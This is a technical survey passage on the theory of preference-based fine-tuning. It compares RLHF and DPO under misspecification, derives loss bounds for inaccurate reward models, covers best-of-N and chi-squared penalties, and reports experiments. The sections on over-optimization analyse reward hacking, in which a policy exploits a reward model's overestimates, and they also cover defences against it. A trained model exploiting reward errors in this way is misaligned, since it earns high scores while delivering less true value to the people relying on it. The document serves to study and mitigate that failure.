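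The construction makes several special assumptions:

- The learner already knows the correct parameters for the second token.
- Every response in the data repeats the same token twice.
- The reference policy chooses the second token in the same way whatever the first token was.
- The features of the second token contain a term designed to add the dense part.

The lower bound also assumes the dense part is unknown. A learner who knows the features, the reference policy and the second token's parameters could calculate the dense part, subtract it and search for the sparse remainder, but DPO as people use it does not do this. The result is therefore best read as showing how DPO can lose sparsity, not as an estimate of how much extra data it needs.

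### Experiments with GPT-2 Large

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of harmful and harmless answers. They took the "true" reward from an existing harmlessness model of the same size, so they could measure success exactly. They ran every experiment with three random seeds.

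Shi and colleagues weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last layer block and output head on comparisons. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak, and online DPO did better when only the reward model was weak. Online DPO again did better when both were weak, which they attribute to the reward model being weaker than the policy. When neither was weak, RLHF's advantage over online DPO grew as they increased the reward scale from 0.4 to 1 to 4. They had predicted this because online DPO approximates the penalized objective less well when rewards are large.

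These results match the four cases, but the experimental design made a match more likely. In the "strong reward" conditions, RLHF received the true reward function, whereas online DPO learned from comparisons generated by it. Some of RLHF's advantage could come from that extra information. Training all layers also does not guarantee that the policy class contains π*, so the labels "realizable" and "misspecified" refer to higher and lower capacity.

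A separate experiment compared the data efficiency of a reward model and a DPO policy. Both started from the same network and were trained on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, once for which answer was better and once for which was safer. All models fitted at least 85% of their training comparisons. The reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward as the number of comparisons fell. This result is expected if the policy has the harder target to learn, but the experiment did not test whether sparsity is the reason.

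For larger models, Shi and colleagues rely on earlier studies. In their reading, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (both 2024) found that RLHF outperformed DPO when the reward model was perfect or good, and the original DPO paper found the opposite when it was weak. None of these studies set out to vary which model class contained the truth, so whether they agree with the theory depends on how one classifies each reward model afterwards.

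### Whether rewards or policies are harder to represent

Researchers still dispute which of the four cases is typical in practice. The dispute starts from the puzzling observation that RLHF often outperforms DPO, even though RLHF's reward model learns only from comparisons that DPO could use directly. Putting this model between the data and the policy can lose information but cannot add any.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues proposed an explanation in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), which Shi and colleagues summarize. Swamy and colleagues show that RLHF and DPO perform equally well if the reward and policy classes correspond exactly. They suggest that for many tasks checking an answer is simpler than producing one, which they call the generation-verification gap. If the true reward is simple, it takes few comparisons to learn, and RLHF then only has to search among policies that are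 optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches the whole policy class. Shi and colleagues report that experiments by Swamy and colleagues support this, including one with a 1.4-billion-parameter model in which online data did little to improve DPO.

Factoring shows how much harder the optimal policy could be to compute than the reward. Suppose the prompt is the product of two large primes and a response earns 1 if it states both of them. A reward model only has to multiply two numbers. If β is small, the optimal policy has to get the first digit of a factor right, which requires it to have factored the number already.

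Shi and colleagues extend the argument to policies and reward models of equal size. They consider the policy more prone to misspecification because it must represent the regularized Q* for every unfinished text. They note that developers get acceptable results with reward models much smaller than the policy. In OpenAI's 2022 work on instruction following, the reward model had 6 billion parameters and the policy had 175 billion.

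The same numbers can support the opposite view, and Shi and colleagues begin with this pair of models as an example of why one should not assume that the reward model can represent the true reward. Acceptable results from a small reward model show that its errors are tolerable under a penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference, but not that the errors are zero or that DPO with the larger model would do worse.

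Comparing the sizes of the policy and reward classes cannot settle the disagreement, because every policy class defines a class of implicit rewards of the same size, and every reward class defines a class of optimal policies that is no larger. The disagreement is about what one network can compute. A simple reward always has an optimal policy, but a network may be unable to compute that policy's next-token probabilities in a single pass. This favours Swamy and colleagues' position when answers are hard to find but easy to check. When the preference is about tone or length, the first few tokens may settle most of the reward, so there is little reason to expect a gap between DPO and RLHF.

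#### When the comparisons do not come from a reward

Xu, Ye and colleagues put more weight on errors in the reward. They classify RLHF with proximal policy optimization (PPO), its usual training algorithm, as sensitive to a misspecified reward model. They classify DPO as robust to one, but dependent on a correctly specified reference policy. DPO is robust in the sense that it has no separate reward model to misspecify. But the projection result shows that its policy class still implies a reward class, so the policy class limits its robustness.

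They also question the Bradley–Terry model, which both DPO and RLHF assume. It derives every comparison from a single reward, so preferences can never form a cycle, with A usually preferred to B, B to C and C to A. According to the studies they cite, human preferences often violate conditions like this. In that case no reward function explains the data, and a larger policy or reward network does not help.

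Their alternative drops the reward and estimates how often people would prefer a policy's responses to those of the reference policy. It computes an initial estimate from a preference model, which need not be Bradley–Terry, then corrects that estimate using the observed comparisons, weighted by the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference policy's. The estimate converges to the true value as the data grow if either the preference model or the reference policy is correct.

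For example, suppose the reference policy writes A or B with equal probability, and people prefer A to B 80% of the time. A policy that always writes A then has a win rate of 65% against the reference policy, because half of its comparisons are against B and the other half are against another A, which counts as 50%. A preference model that assigns 50% to every comparison would estimate this win rate as 50%. If the learner knows the reference policy, the correction adds the missing 15 points. If the learner instead uses a wrong estimate in which the reference policy writes A 80% of the time, the correction adds only about 9 points. With a correct preference model, the wrong estimate would not matter because there would be nothing to correct.

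Training then maximizes the estimate, minus the usual penalty, over the available policies. If the estimate is accurate, the result is the best policy in the class by this measure, however small the class is. But long responses are hard to estimate accurately, because the correction multiplies each comparison by a probability ratio that can grow exponentially with length. Xu and colleagues clip large ratios to keep training stable, which removes some of the protection against a wrong preference model.

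## Performance bounds when the learned reward is inaccurate

Suppose a reward model r̂ differs from the true reward r by a known amount. How much true reward a policy can lose by maximizing r̂ depends on whether this amount is the maximum error over all responses or the average error over typical ones.

### From reward error to lost reward

If r̂ is within ε of r for every prompt and response, the loss is at most 2ε. Let J(π) be a policy's average true reward and Ĵ(π) its average learned reward. Let π* be the best policy in the class for J and π̂ the best for Ĵ. Then

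J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The outer brackets are at most ε each, and the middle one is at most 0 because π̂ maximizes Ĵ, so the total loss is at most 2ε. For example, if two responses have true rewards 0.70 and 0.52, a reward model with ε = 0.1 may score them 0.60 and 0.62. The policy then picks the worse response and loses 0.18, just under the limit of 0.20. The bound holds for any policy class. It also holds with a KL penalty, because the penalty is the same for both rewards.

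A uniform error bound is rarely available. Developers usually fit reward models to responses from the reference policy, so what they can hope to control is the mean squared error on such responses, ε² = E_ref[(r̂ − r)²]. To carry this error over to another policy, define its coverage coefficient as

C(π) = average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses drawn from π

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of |r̂ − r| under π is at most √C(π) · ε, so the same decomposition gives

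J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ( √C(π*) + √C(π̂) ) · ε

Suppose the reference policy gives a worthless response once in 10,000 times, and the reward model scores it 1 instead of 0 but is exact everywhere else. Then ε is only 0.01. A policy that always gives this response has C = 10,000, so √C · ε = √10,000 · 0.01 = 1, which is exactly how much the reward model overrates the policy.

This coefficient averages the ratio, whereas the coverage coefficient in the section on language-model training is the largest ratio. The average can be much smaller. A policy that raises a one-in-a-million response to 1% and otherwise matches the reference has a largest ratio of 10,000 but an average of only about 101.

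In the bound, C(π*) describes a fixed policy that the learner is meant to match, while C(π̂) describes a policy that the learner chose because the reward model r̂ scores it highly. That score may come from r̂'s largest overestimates. Researchers call the resulting loss over-optimization or reward hacking.

No method can avoid the dependence on C(π*). Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that for any algorithm and any value C* from 16 up to the largest possible coverage coefficient, there are rewards for which the algorithm loses at least ¼ · √C* · ε to some policy with C(π*) ≤ C*. For example, suppose there are 16 equally likely responses and the reward model scores them all 0, but one, unknown to the learner, has a true reward of 1 and the rest have 0. Then ε is ¼, the best policy has a coefficient of 16, and a learner that has to guess loses 15/16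 on average. The rest of the paper shows that the dependence on C(π̂) can be avoided.

### Best-of-N sampling

The simplest way to use a reward model needs no training. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. Suppose 10% of responses are good, with a true reward of 0.9 that the model scores correctly. One in 10,000 is the worthless response that it scores 1, and the rest are worth 0 and score 0. The average true reward is then 0.9 times the probability that the N draws contain a good response and no worthless response with a score of 1:

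| N | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 66 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Drawing more responses at first helps to find a good one, but eventually it helps to find one that the reward model mistakenly overrates. The true reward peaks at N = 66 draws while the reward model's score keeps rising, so the decline can't be detected from the score.

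Huang and colleagues prove that the loss relative to any policy π* is at most of order

R_max · C(π*) · log(R_max/ε)/N + √N · ε

once N is at least of order C(π*) · log(R_max/ε), where rewards lie between 0 and R_max. Both terms have a simple explanation. A response can win only if it is among the N draws, so best-of-N multiplies its probability by at most N. Its coverage coefficient is therefore at most N, which gives the second term. The first term comes from responses that π* gives far more often than the reference policy does. By Markov's inequality, responses whose ratio exceeds M make up at most a share C(π*)/M of what π* produces, and about M draws, up to the logarithm, are enough to imitate the remainder.

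The best choice of N balances the two terms and leaves a loss of order

( R_max · C(π*) · ε² · log(R_max/ε) )^{1/3}

In the example, C(π*) is 10 and ε is 0.01. With constants of 1, the formula gives 0.17 at N ≈ 277, whereas √C(π*) · ε is only 0.03. The ratio between the two grows as the reward model improves. Up to logarithms, dividing ε by 1,000 divides the unavoidable loss by 1,000 but this bound by only 100.

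A matching lower bound shows that best-of-N cannot guarantee a better rate than the slower one. For every N there is a problem whose coverage coefficient is constant up to logarithmic factors and in which best-of-N loses at least on the order of ε^{2/3}. Any algorithm can lose about 1/N when it draws too few responses, and best-of-N can lose about √N · ε to errors in rare responses when it draws many. These two losses are equal at N = ε^{−2/3}. For ε = 0.001, that is 100 draws and a loss of about 0.01, ten times the reward model's error.

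Best-of-N does better when the ratio π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) never exceeds some constant C_∞. The chance that the N draws miss a response that π* would give then falls as exp(−N/C_∞), so about C_∞ · log(R_max/ε) draws are enough, and the loss is of order √C_∞ · ε up to a logarithm. In the example, C_∞ is also 10 because the best policy raises the probability of every good response by the same factor, but in general C_∞ can be exponentially larger than the average coefficient.

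#### A pessimistic alternative

Best-of-N has one setting, N, which controls both how many responses it examines and how far it trusts the scores. Huang and colleagues separate these roles in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It aims to sample from

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max{ 0, (r̂(x, y) − λ)/β }

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1:

1. Draw N responses, score them, and choose λ so that the average of max{0, (r̂ − λ)/β} over them is 1.
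2. Draw again from the reference policy, accepting each response with a probability proportional to this weight, and return the first accepted one. If it accepts none of N draws, return one more draw without a test.

In the example, β = ε/√C(π*) ≈ 0.0032 gives λ ≈ 0.87. The distribution then puts 99.6% of its probability on good responses and 0.4% on the worthless one, which gives a true reward of 0.896. This is slightly better than best-of-N at its peak, and more draws only bring the algorithm closer to this distribution.

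The general guarantee is a loss of order √C(π*) · ε with about √C(π*) · R_max/ε draws, up to logarithmic factors, and it holds for all larger N. The true reward may still fall as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level. The ideal β depends on the reward model's error and on coverage, and practitioners usually know neither. They can tune β, but no choice of N lets best-of-N match the guarantee in general.

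### A penalty that grows as fast as the error

The pessimistic algorithm samples from the distribution that exactly maximizes the average score minus β times the χ²-divergence from the reference policy. This divergence equals (C(π) − 1)/2, so the penalty increases with C(π), the coefficient that determines how much the reward model's error can matter.

A short calculation shows why this works. Let π̂ maximize Ĵ(π) − βC(π) over a policy class. In the earlier decomposition, the middle bracket is now at most βC(π*) − βC(π̂), so

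J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ √C(π*) · ε + βC(π*) + [ √C(π̂) · ε − βC(π̂) ]

The last bracket is at most ε²/(4β) for any policy the learner returns, because the penalty eventually exceeds the square-root term. Choosing β = ε/(2√C(π*)) makes the total at most 2√C(π*) · ε. The calculation applies to any policy π* in the class, even if the class contains no unrestricted optimum. Reward misspecification affects the bound only through ε.

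A KL penalty cannot replace the χ² penalty in this argument. For the policy that always gives the one-in-10,000 response, the KL divergence is log 10,000 ≈ 9.2, while √C is 100. The possible error grows much faster than the KL divergence, and the optimal policies reflect this. With rewards between 0 and 1, a response's probability can grow by a factor of up to about e^{1/β} under a KL penalty, but only by a factor of order 1 + 1/β under a χ² penalty. At β = 0.05, e^{1/β} is about 485 million and 1 + 1/β is 21. These are also approximately the numbers of draws from the reference policy that rejection sampling needs to produce one sample from each optimal policy.

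#### Where the KL penalty fails

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with four responses and n comparisons. A safe response has reward ½ and reference probability ½. Two rare responses each have reference probability 1/(2n), one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. The last response has reward 0. For n = 1,000, the data have about a 14% chance of containing neither rare response. The learner then cannot tell which of the two is good, and may choose a reward model that swaps their rewards.

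The learner could still do well by giving the safe response. With the wrong reward model, the penalized optimum for n = 1,000 is as follows:

| Penalty | β | Probability of the safe response | Loss relative to the safe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.032 | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| KL | 0.145 | 94% | 0.03 |
| χ² | 0.032 | 99% | 0.004 |

A carefully chosen KL penalty therefore limits the loss in this problem, but a penalty that strong reduces the reward elsewhere. Suppose the same β also applies to a second prompt with two equally likely responses, whose rewards differ by Δ = 1/(2 log n). If β is below Δ, the policy loses about ¼ or more on the first prompt. If β is above Δ, it loses at least 0.27 · Δ on the second, even when the reward model is exact there. Squaring n only halves this second loss, while the loss under a χ² penalty falls as 1/√n. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate problem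 to prove that DPO fails in this way for every β.

Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses the logarithm of the ratio u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), χPO uses u + log u and clips the resulting reward differences. This corresponds to a χ² penalty plus a KL penalty. The KL part keeps all probabilities positive, so that the policy still determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt. With a suitable β and n comparisons of responses from the reference policy, the loss relative to a policy π* is at most of order

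V_max · e^{2R_max} · √( C(π*) · log(|Π|/δ) / n )

where V_max bounds the differences in implicit reward. The corresponding bounds for DPO depend on the largest coverage coefficient of *any* policy in the class.

This guarantee again requires realizability, meaning that the policy class must contain the optimal policy for the mixed penalty. If it does not, χPO fits the closest implicit reward that the class can express, and the comparison counts affect the result as they do for DPO. Fitting a separate reward model and then applying the χ² penalty avoids this requirement on the policy class but requires an accurate reward model.

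DPO+SFT, a seemingly simpler repair, reverses the sign of XPO's exploration term so that DPO's objective favors policies that keep reference responses likely. Huang and colleagues show that this method also fails unless the policy class is convex, a condition that is unrealistic for language models.

### When the error is small everywhere

A KL penalty works much better if the reward model is never far off. For an unrestricted policy class, the section on language-model training showed that the loss in the penalized objective is β · KL(π̂‖π*), where π̂ is now the optimal policy for r̂. The logarithm of π̂/π* equals (r̂ − r)/β plus a constant for each prompt, so if |r̂ − r| ≤ ε it varies by at most 2ε/β. Hoeffding's lemma then gives

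loss ≤ β · (2ε/β)²/8 = ε²/(2β)

For ε = β = 0.1, the quadratic bound is 0.05, while the general bound of 2ε is 0.20. The quadratic bound is tighter whenever ε is below 4β.

Hong and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a learner that collects rewards while it learns. If some function in the class is within ζ of the true reward everywhere, misspecification adds a term of order Tζ²/β to the total shortfall over T rounds. At ζ = 0.05 and β = 0.1, this term is 0.025 per round, up to constants. The bound has no coverage coefficient because the learner observes rewards for its own responses.

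For an MDP with H steps, the added term is of order H³Tζ²/β. With the same ζ and β and a horizon of 10, this comes to 25 per episode, which exceeds the maximum total reward of 10, so the bound is useful only for a much smaller ζ. The definition of ζ also changes, since the class must now come within ζ of every regularized Bellman backup that the algorithm computes, not just a reward function. This is approximate Bellman completeness for those backups only, a weaker condition than completeness for the whole class.

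The theorems assume light-tailed reward noise, and the algorithms add ζ to their estimates as a bonus. If ζ is unknown, Hong and colleagues suggest running the algorithm with a range of candidate values and selecting among them, which adds some overhead. The most restrictive assumption is that the error is small at *every* response, including those the reference policy almost never produces.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

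Without that assumption, a policy can stay very close to the reference in KL divergence and still exploit the reward model. Suppose that under the reference policy the error r̂ − r exceeds t with probability t^{−3} for t ≥ 1. Another policy copies the reference 99.9% of the time and otherwise gives a response whose error exceeds a million. Its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.03, but its average learned reward is more than 1,000 higher than the reference's. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, its average true reward differs from the reference's by at most 0.001.

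The danger from large reward errors depends on how quickly their probability falls with size. Moving a small probability p onto responses with errors above t adds at least p · t to the score and at most p · log(1/P(error > t)) to the KL divergence. If the tail probability falls more slowly than any exponential, the KL divergence needed per unit of score tends to zero as t grows. For a normal distribution, the logarithm grows as t², so more extreme errors require more KL divergence per unit of score.

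Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that when the error in the learned reward is heavy-tailed, some policies obtain arbitrarily high learned reward without any more true reward than the base model. When the error is light-tailed, weakening the KL penalty leads to optimal policies with arbitrarily high true reward. They also searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found the tails consistent with light-tailed error, so their warning applies more to possible future reward sources than to the models they tested.

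Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence

D_α(π‖π_ref) = 1/(α−1) · log E_ref[ (π/π_ref)^α ], with α > 1

At α = 2, the Rényi divergence D_α equals log C(π), so limiting it gives the same solutions as a χ² penalty. The policy in the example above has C = 10¹², and hence a Rényi divergence of about 28, so even a loose limit would exclude it. If the tails of the scores fall at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some θ > 0, a limit on D_α keeps the policy's average score within a finite distance of the reference policy's. This condition allows many heavy tails (θ < 1), but not the power law in the example.

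For best-of-N, Zhang and colleagues bound the increase in learned reward by order (log N)^{1/θ}, and conclude that best-of-N avoids the severe form of the problem. These results limit only the learned reward, so they do not by themselves prevent the true reward from falling. In the table for best-of-N, the learned reward rose by just 0.1 between N = 66 and N = 100,000, while the true reward fell from 0.89 to zero.

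### When reward errors do not matter, or help

The bounds so far assume that the learner finds the policy that is best for its objective, but training stops long before that. Policy-gradient methods, which include PPO, raise the probability of responses that score above the policy's current average and lower the others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse which errors matter to this process in a simplified setting with one prompt, exact gradients, very small steps and no penalty. Policies choose responses with probabilities proportional to the exponential of a linear score, called the logit. If the responses have orthonormal features, the logit of y grows at the rate

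π(y) · ( r̂(y) − current average of r̂ )

Some errors are harmless by this formula. If a poor response is given the wrong score but that score is still below the initial average, its probability generally falls anyway. An error on a response that the initial policy almost never gives also has little effect, because the factor π(y) is tiny. This protection weakens with training. With features of length 1 and score errors of at most 1, the theorem guarantees that the policy stays within a total variation distance of 0.01 of the one trained on true rewards if the affected responses have an initial probability below 0.02 · e^{−10T}, where T is the training time. This threshold is 9 · 10⁻⁷ at T = 1 and 4 · 10⁻¹¹ at T = 2.

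Errors in the reward model can even speed up learning. Suppose a mediocre response has reward 0.5 and probability 30%, the best response has reward 1 and probability 1%, and a third response has reward 0. The average reward is 0.16, so the logit of the mediocre response grows at 0.3 · 0.34 = 0.102 and that of the best at 0.01 · 0.84 = 0.0084. The policy moves towards the mediocre response about 12 times as fast as towards the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that it can then stay near such a response for an arbitrarily long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a reward of 0, the average falls to 0.01, and only the best response's logit grows.

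This does not contradict the loss bounds. A learner that fully optimized its objective could never gain from a wrong reward, so an error can help only by compensating for slow gradient-based learning. Whether it helps also depends on the initial policy. In tasks where answers are checked automatically, Shang and colleagues find that partial credit can hurt when the initial policy gives partly correct answers much more often than fully correct ones.

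The usual test of a reward model is ranking accuracy, which measures how often the model scores the better response higher. Modified versions based on the analysis give less weight to mistakes that should not affect training. In experiments with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these versions usually correlated better with performance after RLHF than ranking accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

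### Measured over-optimization

To measure over-optimization, researchers need a true reward to compare with the score. Huang and colleagues used questions with known answers. They generated 20,000 responses per prompt and scored them with four reward models of different sizes. The table shows the change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, relative to a single response from Phi-3-Mini:

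| Reward model | Parameters | Best of 8,192 | Pessimistic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, as the theory predicts. With the two largest reward models, best-of-N did as well as the pessimistic algorithm. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because answers are either right or wrong. The optimal policy then raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which makes the average and largest ratios equal, and best-of-N is nearly optimal. The comparison favours the pessimistic algorithm somewhat, since it used the best β for each task while N stayed at 8,192. The experiment does not estimate ε and C(π*) or compare the loss with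 the bound, so it tests only the shape of the curve.

For open-ended tasks, researchers often treat a more reliable "gold" reward model as the truth and train the policy on a weaker one. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did this for summaries and instruction following with Pythia and Qwen2.5 models. Like the gradient formula above, their method starts from the observation that training goes wrong when a poor response appears better than its group's average. For each response, they compute how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to move the response's score to the other side of the group average. The required change is the difference between the response's score and the group's average score, divided by the distance between the response's features and the group's average features.

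For example, two responses may both score 0.2 above average, one at a feature distance of 4 and the other at 0.5. Changes of size 0.05 and 0.4, respectively, would reverse these judgments. If the method guards against changes of up to 0.04, it multiplies the first response's contribution to the gradient by 1 − 0.04/0.05 = 0.2 and the second's by 0.9. Ono and colleagues report less reward hacking and the highest win rate under the gold model in most settings. Their method can detect only judgments that small changes would reverse, so a reward model whose errors persist under such changes would still mislead the policy.

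The experiments date from 2025 and 2026, but all their policies come from small open models released in 2024 or earlier. The results support the predicted rise and fall of true reward, but they cannot show how large the effect is in today's largest models. A more capable policy may find reward model errors that a small one never reaches, while a better reward model has fewer errors. The bounds do not determine which effect is stronger.
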